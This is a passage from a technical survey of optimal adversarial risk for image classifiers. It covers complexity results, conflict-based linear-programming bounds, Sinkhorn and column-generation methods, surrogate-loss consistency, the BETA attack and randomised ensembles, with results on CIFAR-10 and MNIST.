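If the number of classes and the dimension both grow with the data, the soft problem is NP-hard too. The construction by Gnecco Heredia and colleagues turns any graph into data for the max norm, with one class and one coordinate for each point. In that norm, the balls around points that all conflict with one another always share a point, so there is a constraint for every such group. Checking whether proposed guarantees satisfy all the constraints requires finding the group with the largest total guarantee, which is NP-hard. Grötschel, Lovász and Schrijver proved in 1981 that a polynomial-time method for solving linear programs of this kind for any weights would also give a polynomial-time method for checking their constraints.

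Finding the best hard classifier is NP-hard even with three classes. The stable set problem is NP-hard even for graphs in which no vertex has more than three neighbours. By Brooks's theorem, the vertices of such a graph can be coloured with three colours so that joined vertices differ, except in separate groups of four mutually joined vertices, which are easy to handle. If we use the colours as classes, the same construction turns the graph into three-class data. Restricting the data to a low dimension doesn't make the problem much easier. In the plane with Euclidean distance, if every data point has its own class, the conflict graph is a unit disk graph, and Clark, Colbourn and Johnson proved in 1990 that the stable set problem is NP-hard for these graphs.

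| Data | Best soft classifier | Best hard classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Two classes | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Three classes, any dimension | Polynomial | NP-hard |
| Any number of classes, on a line | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Any number of classes, in the plane | Polynomial | NP-hard |
| Any number of classes, any dimension | NP-hard | NP-hard |

A polynomial with an exponent of 10 is impractical, let alone one with an exponent of 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image. The optimum can be computed for images only because most potential conflicts do not occur at small budgets.

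### Listing the conflicts

Every subset of a conflict is also a conflict, so we can build the list from the bottom up. We start with pairs, try adding a third point only to pairs that conflict, and continue in the same way. *An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds* (García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues, 2024) speeds this up by merging two conflicts that differ in a single point and testing whether the result is a conflict.

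The test is simple in the max norm, where it is enough to check each pair. With Euclidean distance, the balls of radius ε share a point exactly when some ball of radius ε contains all the data points. Dai and colleagues find the radius of the sphere through m points from the matrix D of their squared distances:

r = 1 / √(2 · 1ᵀ D⁻¹ 1),

where 1 is a vector of m ones. For the equilateral triangle with side 1, this gives r = 1/√3, the budget at which the three balls meet. If the centre of the sphere lies outside the shape that the points span, as it does for an obtuse triangle, a smaller ball also contains them all, and the calculation has to use that ball instead. Once we know the distances, the number of pixels no longer matters.

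### Leaving out the larger conflicts

The list is much shorter if we include only conflicts of size L or smaller. With ten classes of 100 points, there are at most 450,000 pairs and 120 million triples. Leaving out constraints cannot lower the defender's optimal accuracy, so the result is still a lower bound on the adversarial risk. Dai and colleagues interpret it as the exact optimum of an easier game, in which the attacker must give the classifier a list of L classes that includes the true one.

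García Trillos and colleagues bound the loss from truncation. Suppose an optimal attack takes mass δ from each of k data points and moves it to one place. An attacker limited to groups of L can share this mass evenly among all the subgroups of size L. Each data point is in a fraction L/k of the subgroups, so their total weight has to be δk/L instead of δ. The truncated program therefore overstates the optimal robust accuracy by at most

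Σ_{k>L} (k/L − 1) M_k,

where M_k is the total weight of the groups of size k in the optimal attack. Splitting a triple into pairs raises its weight from δ to 1.5δ, for example. Truncation is harmless if the optimal attack hardly uses large groups, however many of them exist.

We don't know M_k without solving the full problem, so Dai and colleagues also compute an upper bound on the optimal risk. Give each data point v a non-negative number q_v, such as its guarantee in the program with pairs only. Then draw data points at random with probabilities proportional to these numbers, and keep a point if it comes up before all the points it conflicts with. No two of the points we keep are in conflict, so some hard classifier protects them all. The probability of keeping v is

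q_v / (q_v + the sum of q_u over the points u in conflict with v).

Some hard classifier achieves a robust accuracy of at least the average of these probabilities, weighted by the data. This bound generalises the Caro–Wei theorem on stable sets. It equals the best hard accuracy, 1/3, for the equilateral triangle with equal weights, but for the cycle of five it is 1/3 and the best hard accuracy is 2/5.

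The optimal soft and hard risks both lie between the truncated bound and this upper bound. If the two bounds are close, neither larger conflicts nor randomising changes the optimal risk much.

Dai and colleagues tested these methods on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits in ten classes, using the full training sets and Euclidean budgets. The lower and upper bounds were close at small budgets. The upper bound rose sharply starting at a budget of about 3 on MNIST and 4.5 on CIFAR-10, where it probably became loose. At a budget of 3, CIFAR-10 had 3 million conflicts of size three and 10 million of size four, but including them did not change the lower bound. In three-class problems, conflicts of size three mattered only when the optimal risk was above about 0.4.

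The guarantees help explain this. A triple matters only if the guarantees for its three points in the solution for pairs sum to more than one, as when all three are 1/2. On MNIST, many points had guarantees near 1/2 at large budgets, but few of these belonged to triples that shared a point.

These are the running times that Dai and colleagues report for CIFAR-10 at a budget of 4, on ten processors:

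| Method | Type of bound on the risk | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs only | Lower | 188 seconds |
| Conflicts of up to three points | Lower | 2.9 hours |
| Conflicts of up to four points | Lower | Unfinished after a day |
| Separate two-class problems | Lower | 328 seconds |
| Random selection of points | Upper | 192 seconds |

Another lower bound comes from solving a separate two-class problem for every pair of classes, then pairing off the classes in the way that is worst for the defender. This method works at larger budgets than the other lower bounds, but its bound is much looser because the attacker has to choose the partner class without looking at the image and the classifier is given the two possible classes.

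García Trillos and colleagues used smaller samples, with 100 images from each of the ten classes, but tested both Euclidean distance and the max norm. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, the bounds from pairs and from triples were nearly identical when the risk was below 0.3.

### Sinkhorn's algorithm

General-purpose solvers struggle when there are millions of conflicts. García Trillos and colleagues therefore also adapt Sinkhorn's algorithm, a standard method in optimal transport. They add a term to the attacker's objective that rewards spreading the mass over many groups, with a strength η. The optimal mass of a group e then has the form

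m_e = exp( (Σ_{v in e} g_v − 1) / η ),

with one adjustable number g_v for each data point. The algorithm starts with every g_v at zero and corrects one class at a time. For each data point v in that class, it compares the weight of v with the mass that the groups currently take from v, and multiplies all the groups that contain v by the ratio of the two. This makes the class exactly right but disturbs the others, so the algorithm next corrects whichever class is furthest off.

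Two conflicting points with weights 0.6 and 0.4 show the effect of the smoothing. The optimal attack pairs a mass of 0.4, which gives a risk of 0.4. With η = 0.05, a common rule of thumb, the smoothed attack pairs almost the same mass. With η = 0.5, it pairs only 0.28. The smoothed attack is allowed but not optimal, so its risk of 0.28 is a valid but loose lower bound on the optimal risk.

If the algorithm stops early, the groups may take slightly too much or too little from some points. A final step scales down the groups that take too much and leaves any unused mass where it is, which restores a genuine attack. The number of operations is at most proportional to

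L² K² · (number of listed conflicts) · log(Kn) / δ²,

where δ is the allowed error. Truncation matters here too, because the number of listed conflicts grows like n^L at worst instead of n^K.

García Trillos and colleagues applied Sinkhorn's algorithm to four classes of MNIST and CIFAR-10 in their earlier paper on multimarginal transport. Dai and colleagues object that the algorithm's bounds reach the true value only as η goes to zero, and they prefer to solve the linear program exactly. The choice seems to depend on problem size, since an approximate attack still gives a valid bound when an exact solver runs out of time.

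### Generating conflicts as needed

An optimal attack needs very few of the possible groups. The attacker's program has one equation for each data point, and a linear program with N equations has an optimal solution with at most N non-zero variables. For a thousand data points in ten classes, an optimal attack therefore needs at most a thousand of the 10^20 possible groups, though we still have to find the right ones.

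Penka (2024), in *Genetic Column Generation for Computing Lower Bounds for Adversarial Classification*, searches for groups of data points that fit in a ball of radius ε, without limiting the groups' size. Penka starts with a list in which each data point is its own group, and solves the attacker's program using only the groups on the list. The search then randomly changes groups used in the current solution, either by adding a point from a new class or by exchanging one point for another. If a new group fits in such a ball, it joins the list, and after a number of trials Penka solves the program again. Every solution is an allowed attack, so the lower bound on the risk is valid whenever the search stops. The bound never gets worse as the search continues, but it may get stuck below the optimum.

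Penka first tested the search on 1,000 points from ten heavily overlapping Gaussian classes in the plane. At the largest budget, 0.28, a complete list contained nearly 10 million conflicts. The genetic search ran for at most five minutes, and its error was below 1% at every budget. Penka then used 3,000 test images from 30 classes of CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. At a Euclidean budget of 5.4, some conflicts had 11 members and the complete search took about 45 minutes. The genetic search was again within 1% of the optimum. At larger budgets it did not converge, and there was no complete search to compare it with.

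The defender's program gives a better way to choose new groups. Solving the program for a short list of groups also gives guarantees that satisfy the constraints on that list. A new group can improve the attack only if its members' current guarantees sum to more than the group's cost, which is 1 with a fixed budget. If no group meets this condition, the guarantees satisfy every constraint and the solution is optimal. But proving that no group does can be as hard as solving the original problem.

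Penka uses this test in a version where the attacker pays for distance. Moving a unit of mass by a distance d costs d²/τ², so the cheapest meeting place for a group is its mean, and the cost of the group is

1 + (1/τ²) Σ_i d(x_i, x̄)².

Every group is now possible, so they cannot all be listed. The search adds only groups that pass the test, and it removes unused ones whenever the list grows beyond 3N. On the Gaussian data, the attack reached the highest possible risk, 0.881, at τ = 5. At that point the defender can do no better than always choosing the largest class, which has 119 of the 1,000 points. On the CIFAR-100 images, the search converged in under 400 seconds for τ up to 7. These risks are not directly comparable with those for a fixed budget.

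### How far trained networks are from the bound

Image classes are far apart compared with the usual budgets. Dai and colleagues found that the average Euclidean distance from an image to the nearest image of another class is between 8.2 and 10.9 for CIFAR-10 and between 4.3 and 7.1 for MNIST, depending on the class. Two images conflict only if they are within twice the budget of each other, so a typical CIFAR-10 image has no conflicts until the budget is above 4.

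Trained networks make errors at much smaller budgets. In 2023, Dai and colleagues compared the bounds with the best certified models, for which one can prove that no attack within the budget succeeds on a given image:

| Data | Euclidean budget | Error of the best certified model | Optimal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.52 | 0.27 | about 0 |
| MNIST | 2.0 | 0.44 | about 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 0.6 | about 0 |
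| CIFAR-10 | 2.0 | 0.8 | about 0 |

Certified errors can overstate how often an attack would succeed, so Dai and colleagues also attacked networks they had trained with TRADES, a method that penalises a network when an attack changes its output. With 1,000 images each of planes, birds and ships from CIFAR-10, the network's error was not much below 0.6 at a budget where the optimal risk was near zero. Always answering "plane" would give an error of 0.67. They measured the error on the training images, so poor generalisation to new images cannot explain the gap between the network's error and the optimal risk.

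Networks have improved since then. In Bunzel's 2026 comparison, the most robust CIFAR-10 network mislabelled about 25% of attacked images. Such tests usually give the attacker a budget of 8/255 in the max norm. Changing all 3,072 values of an image by 8/255 moves it a Euclidean distance of 8/255 · √3072, or about 1.74, so an attacker with a Euclidean budget of 2 can make any change that the max-norm attacker can. The optimal risk on the CIFAR-10 training images is about zero even against this Euclidean attacker, so it is also about zero against the max-norm attacker, and almost all of the 25% lies above the bound.

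So conflicts between the known images do not cause these errors, which must come from the networks, their training or the difficulty of labelling new images. The comparison does not show how much each contributes. It also doesn't show that any method could bring the error on new images close to zero, since most new images probably lie outside all the balls around the training images. The human study by Bartoldson and colleagues suggests that the classes do overlap under attack, even though the overlap does not appear in these 50,000 images.

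### Other losses

Since a bound on the 0-1 risk is often loose for cross-entropy, García Trillos and García Trillos extend the attacker's covering problem to any loss β(f_i(x)) that is convex and does not increase with the probability f_i(x) of the true class. The optimal adversarial risk is minus the smallest value of

λ(X) + Σ_i ∫ φ(dν_i/dλ) dλ + Σ_i C(μ_i, ν_i), where φ(s) = −inf_{t>0} { β(t) s + t }.

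Here dν_i/dλ is the density of the moved class i with respect to the measure λ. For the 0-1 loss, β(t) = 1 − t, so φ(s) is −s for s up to 1 and infinite for larger s. The infinite penalty forces λ to cover every class, which recovers the original covering problem.

For cross-entropy, β(t) = −log t and φ(s) = s log s − s. The best λ is now the sum of the moved classes. Substituting it leaves

−Σ_i ∫ log p_ν(i | x) dν_i(x)

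as the attacker's gain, where p_ν(i | x) is the probability of label i given the moved input x. This is the conditional entropy of the label, so the attacker tries to make the moved inputs as uninformative as possible. For the family of losses ℓ_α from earlier, the formula gives

φ(s) = (α s^{1/α} − s) / (1 − α),

which turns into the hard constraint as α goes to 0 and into the entropy term as α goes to 1.

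In the equilateral triangle example with equal weights, where the three classes have no common point, the optimal attack leaves two equally likely classes at every location. The optimal adversarial cross-entropy is log 2, or 0.69, and the 0-1 bound is 0.5. If ten equally frequent classes can all meet at one point, the cross-entropy is 2.30 and the 0-1 bound is 0.90. Leaving out large groups still gives a lower bound for these losses.

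The optimal classifier for cross-entropy is close to the robust Bayes rule. With a fixed budget, let G_i(x) be the largest guarantee among the class-i data points within ε of x. Then

f_i(x) = G_i(x) / Σ_j G_j(x),

so the rule shares any leftover probability in proportion to the guarantees instead of leaving it open. The guarantees themselves are different, because they now maximise a weighted sum of logarithms.

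### From the sample to the population

All these calculations treat a finite sample as the whole population, so they underestimate the optimal risk. Suppose the labels are fair coin flips independent of the inputs, and the inputs have a density. Even without an attacker, no classifier has a population risk below 1/2. But no two inputs in a sample coincide, so the optimal risk on the sample is zero at ε = 0. The sample optimum without an attacker is also zero for Penka's Gaussian classes, even though they overlap heavily.

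Let R* be the optimal adversarial risk in the population and R*_n the optimal risk on n independent data points. The best classifier for the population has an average risk of R* on such samples. The best classifier for each sample does at least as well, so

E[R*_n] ≤ R*.

The same argument shows that E[R*_n] cannot fall as n grows. Dai and colleagues measured the effect with three classes of MNIST (the digits 1, 4 and 7) and Euclidean distance:

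| Budget | 1,000 training images per class | Full training set | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.003 |
| 2.5 | 0.019 | 0.026 | 0.015 |
| 3 | 0.088 | 0.110 | 0.077 |
| 3.5 | 0.228 | 0.259 | 0.218 |
| 4 | 0.408 | not computed | 0.399 |

The full training set has about six times as many images as the smaller samples, and its optimal risk is higher at every budget where it was computed.

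A sample optimum is rarely much too high. Replacing one data point changes the risk of any classifier on the sample by at most 1/n, so it changes the minimum by at most 1/n too. McDiarmid's inequality, a standard result about such quantities, then implies that with probability at least 1 − δ,

R* ≥ R*_n − √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

With about 3,000 test images and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.022. If the test images are independent draws from the population, we can be 95% confident that no classifier for these three digits has a population adversarial risk below 0.196 at a budget of 3.5. The same argument applies to any number of classes and any fixed budget.

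It is much harder to tell how far the sample optimum lies below R*. Kim and Kwon study the related question of how much worse the optimal classifier for the sample does in the population than the best possible classifier. They replace the fixed budget with a cost that grows smoothly with distance, such as (d(x, x′)/ε)^q with q > 1. If the data has a finite third moment and p is at least 3, the expected excess risk is at most a constant times n^(−1/p). For CIFAR-10, with p = 3,072, halving this bound would take about 10^925 times as much data. The bound improves if the data lies close to a set of much lower dimension, as many researchers believe images do. The actual excess may also be far smaller than the bound.

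Kim and Kwon avoid fixed budgets because a small change in the data can then make the optimal risk jump. Suppose three equally frequent classes sit at (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the attacker can move each point by a distance of up to 1, measured as the sum of the absolute changes in the two coordinates. The attacker can send all three points to the origin, so the optimal risk is 2/3. If the third point starts even slightly further left, the attacker can no longer make it coincide with either of the others. It can still confuse classes 1 and 2, so the optimal risk drops to 1/3.

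The jump depends on the exact budget, as do the differences between open and closed balls in an earlier section. With a slightly larger budget, a small enough shift of the third point changes nothing. Kim and Kwon also argue that the optimal classifiers in this example cannot converge to an optimal one, because an optimal rule for the original three points must give each class probability 1/3 at the origin. This is wrong, since always answering 1 is also optimal for those points.

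For smooth costs, Kim and Kwon prove two central limit theorems in 2026. Let G be the optimal guarantee of a data point drawn at random from the population. For large n,

√n (R*_n − E[R*_n]) is approximately normal with mean 0 and variance Var(G).

The cost must be a symmetric, strictly convex function of x − x′ that grows faster than linearly and meets a geometric condition. Powers of the distance with an exponent above 1 meet these conditions on the cost. The optimal guarantees must also be unique.

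A case with two data points shows why uniqueness matters. Suppose they belong to different classes and it costs κ, less than 1, to bring a unit of mass from each to a common place. If p̂ is the share of class 1 in the sample, the optimal risk is

R*_n = (1 − κ) min(p̂, 1 − p̂).

If class 1 makes up 60% of the population, the minimum is almost always 1 − p̂ in a large sample, and its fluctuations are approximately normal. If the classes are equally frequent, any deviation of p̂ from 1/2 lowers the risk, so the fluctuations are one-sided and not normal. In that case, the optimal guarantees can be 1 and κ, κ and 1, or anything in between. The sample optimum is also biased. With κ close to 0 and 100 data points, it averages about 0.46, while the population value is close to 0.50.

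Kim and Kwon prove that the guarantees are unique for two classes if the measures have densities and connected supports and the optimal attack leaves some of the data unpaired. For three or more classes, they have to assume that the guarantees are unique, but they show that the optimal attack is unique for any number of classes if the measures have densities.

This first theorem describes how R*_n varies around its average, which may lie well below R*. The other theorem removes this bias by adding the same kind of noise to the inputs of the sample and of the population. The difference between the two optimal risks, multiplied by √n, is then approximately normal with mean zero. The noise needs a sufficiently smooth density, such as a Gaussian, the data must not have heavy tails, and the guarantees for the noisy population must be unique. But the result is about the optimal risk for noisy inputs,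 which can differ from R*. The noise also turns the finite sample into a continuous distribution, so the linear programs in this section no longer compute its optimal risk exactly.

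## From the relaxed problem to trained neural networks

The theory so far concerns the best classifier in F. Engineers instead train a network of fixed architecture, minimise a loss other than the 0-1 loss, and usually output the class with the largest score. Each of these choices can reduce robustness.

### Searching over weights

Most networks compute a score z_i for each class in their last layer and convert the scores to probabilities with the softmax formula,

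f_i(x) = e^{z_i(x)} / Σ_j e^{z_j(x)}.

The network's output lies in the simplex, so the network belongs to F. But training adjusts the weights, and the adversarial risk is not convex in them.

The difficulty already appears in a network with a single weight b, whose output switches steeply from class 1 to class 2 at position b on the real line. As in an earlier example, class 1 has mass 0.30 at 0 and 0.20 at 4, and class 2 has mass 0.25 at 2 and 0.25 at 6, but the budget is now only 0.5. The adversarial risk is 0.25 at b = 5, 0.45 at b = 3 and 0.20 at b = 1. Training that starts at b = 5 and moves in small steps gets stuck, because it would have to pass through values with higher risk to reach b = 1. In F, we can mix the rules for b = 5 and b = 1 directly, and the risk falls steadily from 0.25 to 0.20 as we shift the mixture towards the second. No value of b produces these mixtures, or the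 best rule, which switches label at 1, 3 and 5 and has zero risk.

Larger networks can represent far more, but theorems about F still don't carry over automatically. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues (2023) give this warning about results that cover all measurable classifiers. Searching a smaller set is not easier either, because minimising the adversarial 0-1 loss is NP-hard for most sets of classifiers, according to *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (2021).

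For images, a lack of flexibility is probably not the main obstacle. A typical CIFAR-10 image is more than 8 units of Euclidean distance from the nearest image of another class. With a budget of 1, the network's probabilities can change from one class to the other over about 6 units, so a fairly smooth function would be enough.

### Consistency, and how an attacker breaks it

The error rate of a hard classifier changes in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives training no direction to follow. Training therefore minimises a surrogate, a smoother loss that stands in for the 0-1 loss. With two classes, let s(x) = z_1(x) − z_2(x), and let the label be 1 if s(x) is positive and 2 otherwise. Many surrogates charge φ(s(x)) when the true class is 1 and φ(−s(x)) when it is 2, for some decreasing function φ. Cross-entropy is the case φ(a) = log(1 + e^{−a}). The adversarial surrogate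 risk is

∫ sup φ(s(x′)) dμ_1(x) + ∫ sup φ(−s(x′)) dμ_2(x),

with both suprema over the ball around x.

A surrogate is consistent for a data distribution if driving the surrogate risk toward its minimum always drives the error rate of the resulting labels toward its minimum. Without an attacker, a convex φ is consistent for every distribution exactly when it has a negative slope at zero, as cross-entropy does. The proof considers each input x separately. The best score at x is positive if class 1 is more probable there and negative if class 2 is. If the classes are equally probable, the best score for cross-entropy is zero, so tiny deviations from zero decide the label, but they don't affect the error rate because both labels are equally likely to be correct.

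With an attacker, they can cause many errors. In the two-point example from the start, x_0 always belongs to class 1, x_1 always belongs to class 2, and the attacker can swap them. Let the score be 1/n at x_0 and −1/n at x_1. After the swap, the cross-entropy is log(1 + e^{1/n}), which tends to log 2 as n grows. This limit is optimal, because the attacker can send both points to the same place, where the average of φ(a) and φ(−a) is at least φ(0) = log 2. With n = 100, the cross-entropy is already 0.698, compared with the optimum of 0.693. But for every n, these scores give the wrong label on every attacked input, while a constant rule is wrong on only half of them.

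The problem comes from turning scores into labels. For n = 100, the network gives class 1 probability 0.5025 at x_0 and 0.4975 at x_1. If the system drew its label from these probabilities, its adversarial risk would be 0.5025, which is almost optimal.

Researchers found this failure in stages. *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* (2020) proved that no convex surrogate is calibrated under attack for linear classifiers. Calibration is a weaker property than consistency and considers one input at a time. *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* extended the result to networks with one hidden layer and showed that calibration does not guarantee consistency when there is an attacker. In *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (2022), Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues proved that no convex φ is calibrated or consistent over all measurable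 score functions. They also objected that the two earlier papers count a score of exactly zero as an error for both classes. Under that convention, convex losses fail even without an attacker, because minimizing them can produce a score of zero wherever the classes are equally likely.

Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, then found the exact condition. A surrogate is consistent under attack for every distribution if and only if

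inf_a ( φ(a) + φ(−a) ) / 2 < φ(0).

This means that at a tie, a decisive score must have a lower average loss than a score of zero. Convex losses never satisfy this condition, because the average of φ(a) and φ(−a) is at least φ(0). The ρ-margin loss, which is 1 for negative scores, falls linearly to 0 at ρ, and stays there, does satisfy it. In the two-point example, scores near zero have a risk close to 1 under this loss, and a constant score of ρ has a risk of 1/2, so training can lower the risk by moving away from the tie.

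Another is the sigmoid loss shifted by some τ > 0,

φ(a) = 1 / (1 + e^{a − τ}),

which Meunier and colleagues had proposed. Without the shift, the sigmoid loss fails the condition, since φ(a) and φ(−a) always sum to one. The unshifted loss is also familiar: it equals 1 − f_1(x), the extended 0-1 loss of a softmax output. So with two classes, the relaxed problem has an exact solution whose labels are optimal, but a nearly exact solution can have labels that are wrong twice as often as necessary. A cut-off other than 1/2 can avoid this, because the thresholding identity guarantees that some cut-off gives a hard rule at least as good as f. In the two-point example, any cut-off below 0.4975 or above 0.5025 gives an optimal constant rule.

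### When cross-entropy still works

The condition of Frank and Niles-Weed asks for consistency on every distribution, and the distributions that break cross-entropy may be unusual. If some classifier has zero adversarial risk, Meunier and colleagues prove that any surrogate that is consistent without an attacker is also consistent with one. In this case we can even bound the error directly. Whenever the label with the largest probability is wrong, the true class has probability at most 1/2, so the cross-entropy is at least log 2. For any number of classes,

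adversarial error ≤ (adversarial cross-entropy) / log 2.

The optimal risk on the CIFAR-10 training images is about zero at the usual budgets. A network that drove the adversarial cross-entropy on these images to zero would therefore make no errors on them under attack. The failure of consistency does not explain why networks make so many errors on them under attack.

When the classes do overlap under attack, consistency depends on how much data the attacker can leave at a tie. For two classes with densities, *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* proves that a convex surrogate such as cross-entropy is consistent exactly when the robust optimum is unique up to degeneracy, as described in the section on two classes. The two Gaussian classes with the same variance from the earlier example meet this condition when the budget is small enough.

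Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, adds rates. Suppose that after some attack that is optimal against the surrogate, the probability of class 1 is almost nowhere within α of 1/2. Then

excess adversarial error ≤ 2.62 · (excess surrogate risk) / (φ(0) − m),

where "excess" means the amount above the optimum and m is the lowest average surrogate loss at an input where class 1 has probability 1/2 − α. For cross-entropy with α = 1/4, φ(0) is 0.693 and m is 0.562, so the factor is about 20. To guarantee an error rate within 0.01 of the optimum, training has to bring the cross-entropy within 0.0005 of its own optimum.

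Frank's example for α = 1/4 has inputs spread uniformly over two intervals of length 1, separated by a gap of at least twice the budget. Class 1 has probability 1/4 in the left interval and 3/4 in the right one. If we close the gap, we get the example from the section on two classes. The robust optimum is then not unique for any positive budget, and cross-entropy is no longer consistent. The label probabilities of the original data are the same in both cases, so they don't determine whether the bound applies. For the two Gaussian classes, the attacker leaves some data arbitrarily close to a tie, so no positive α works. Frank proves a weaker bound for this case, which deteriorates as the budget approaches half the distance between the means, where uniqueness fails.

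### More than two classes

These results range over all measurable score functions. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (Zhong, 2025) studies a fixed set H of score functions, such as linear models or networks with one hidden layer, and allows more than two classes. An H-consistency bound limits how much a function's error rate can exceed the lowest in H, given how much its surrogate loss exceeds the lowest in H. The bound holds for every function in H, including a network whose training stopped short of the optimum. The bounds include correction terms called minimizability gaps, which arise because H may not contain a single function that is best at every input.

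For two classes, Zhong proves that under mild assumptions, no useful bound of this kind exists for the worst-case version of any convex loss, or of the sigmoid loss. Some of the multiclass results are similarly negative. Zhong also constructs smooth adversarial versions of a family of losses that contains cross-entropy, and proves bounds for them. In Zhong's experiments, networks trained with these losses were more accurate than those trained with TRADES in every setting, both with and without an attack.

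This work targets the error rate of the label with the largest score, so minimizing even a perfect bound on that rate leads towards the best hard classifier in the set. With three or more classes, that classifier can be worse than the best soft one.

### Should the attacker maximise the same loss?

Adversarial training usually alternates between an attack, which perturbs each training image to make the cross-entropy high, and an update to the network's weights to lower the cross-entropy on the perturbed images. The most common attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes repeated small steps that raise the loss and returns to the nearest point in the ball whenever a step leaves it.

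Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, argue that the attacker should not maximise cross-entropy. Suppose there are ten classes, the true class is 1, and the attacker can reach two points:

| Point | Class 1 | Class 2 | Each other class | Cross-entropy | Label with the largest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 2.21 | 1 (correct) |
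| B | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0 | 0.71 | 2 (wrong) |

An attacker who maximises cross-entropy picks A and misses the error at B. Such an attack makes a network look more robust than it is, and it trains the network on the wrong point. (If the system draws its label at random, A really is the better attack, since the chance of an error is 0.89 there and 0.51 at B. The argument depends on the system choosing the largest score.)

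By the log 2 bound above, a network with a low worst-case cross-entropy also has a low adversarial error, so Robey and colleagues go too far in concluding that the usual surrogate "voids all guarantees" on robustness. But the surrogate does not guarantee the converse. The point with the highest cross-entropy may be classified correctly, and the network with the lowest worst-case cross-entropy may not have the lowest adversarial error.

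Their remedy gives the two players different objectives. For each wrong class j, the attacker looks for the allowed x′ with the largest value of

z_j(x′) − z_y(x′),

where y is the true class, and then keeps the best of these K − 1 points. If its value is positive, the network mislabels it. If no value is positive, no attack can succeed on this image. The network then minimises cross-entropy at the chosen point. Since the players no longer maximise and minimise the same quantity, the game is not zero-sum. The cross-entropy at the chosen point still bounds the adversarial error, and it is never higher than the worst-case cross-entropy, so the new bound is at least as tight.

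Robey and colleagues tested their attack, which they call BETA, on CIFAR-10 with the usual budget of 8/255. They focused mainly on robust overfitting, in which a network's accuracy on attacked test images peaks partway through training and then falls. The table gives accuracies in per cent for ResNet-18, a moderate-sized network. "Best" is the version that did best on separate validation images, and "last" is the version at the end of training. APGD is a stronger variant of PGD.

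| Training method | No attack, best | BETA attack, best | BETA attack, last | APGD attack, best | APGD attack, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.7 | 43.6 | 40.2 | 44.4 | 42.6 |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 81.6 | 44.3 | 41.0 | 43.3 | 41.3 |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.4 | 44.5 | 44.4 | 44.3 | 44.1 |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.1 | 46.9 | 45.9 | 45.3 | 45.3 |

Training with BETA nearly eliminates the decline, but stopping the other methods at the right time removes most of its advantage. BETA may be more useful as a test of robustness. On nine leading CIFAR-10 networks, its accuracy estimates were within 0.2 percentage points of those from AutoAttack, a standard battery of four attacks. BETA used 30 steps and no restarts, while AutoAttack used 100 steps and five restarts.

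The new formulation doesn't restore consistency. With two classes, the cross-entropy rises whenever the wrong score increases relative to the right one, so both attackers choose the same points and training doesn't change. The two-point counterexample therefore applies to BETA as well. Robey and colleagues leave the connection with Frank and Niles-Weed's results to future work.

### Choosing the largest score at a tie

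Even if training produced an optimal soft classifier, deployed systems would usually output the class with the largest probability, which makes the classifier hard. Its robust accuracy is then at most that of the best hard classifier, so the advantage of the probabilistic optimum is lost.

Picking the class with the largest score loses the soft classifier's advantage at ties. In the triangle of three equally weighted points, the optimal soft classifier splits its probability evenly between two classes in each overlap, so a label drawn at random from those probabilities is right half the time. A rule that picks the largest score always misclassifies at least one of the two classes there.

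In a trained network, small errors break these ties. Suppose class 1 has probability 0.501 in its overlap with class 2, class 2 has 0.501 in its overlap with class 3, and class 3 has 0.501 in its overlap with class 1. If the prediction is drawn at random from these probabilities, the robust accuracy is 0.499, almost the optimal 0.5. If the prediction is the class with the largest score, every class is misclassified in one of its two overlaps, and the robust accuracy is zero. If the errors instead favor class 1 in both of its overlaps, predicting the largest score gives a robust accuracy of 1/3, the best a hard rule can do. Training on the soft risk hardly distinguishes between these outcomes.

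Drawing the label from the softmax output would preserve the advantage but add errors elsewhere. If a network gives the right class probability 0.7 on ordinary images, choosing the largest score is always right, while drawing is wrong 30% of the time. Networks trained with cross-entropy also learn different probabilities from those that are optimal for the 0-1 loss. Drawing the label is therefore worthwhile only if the network puts nearly all the probability on one class outside the overlaps and splits it evenly inside them.

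Methods that certify robustness have the same limitation at ties. *CEAR* (2026) applies randomised smoothing to each network in an ensemble, so the ensemble classifies many noisy copies of an input. It certifies a radius within which the prediction cannot change, and the radius grows with the probability of the top class. It issues a certificate only if a lower confidence bound on this probability is above 0.5, so an input where two classes share the probability equally never gets one.

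### Randomised ensembles on real images

Randomised ensembles keep the random draw. In 2020, Pinot and colleagues built one from two networks. They trained the first adversarially, attacked it, and trained the second normally on the attacked images. The ensemble uses the first network with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, they reported an accuracy of 0.55 under attack, compared with 0.42 for a single adversarially trained network. Without an attack, accuracy was 0.80 for the ensemble and 0.83 for the single network.

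These numbers cannot all describe the strongest attack. Suppose the first network in the ensemble is as vulnerable as the single network. An attacker who ignores the second network leaves the first one right on 42% of images. Even if the second network is right on every image, the ensemble's accuracy is then at most

0.8 · 0.42 + 0.2 = 0.536,

which is already below 0.55. The attacker can probably do much better. In the same experiments, an ordinary network had an accuracy of zero under attack. If the second network is that fragile, the attacker can fool it on the 42% of images where the first network holds, and fool the first network on the rest. The accuracy is then at most

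0.42 · 0.8 + 0.58 · 0.2 = 0.452.

The real gain from randomising would be at most about three percentage points. It would disappear if the attacker could fool both networks at once on more than 28% of the images where the first is vulnerable.

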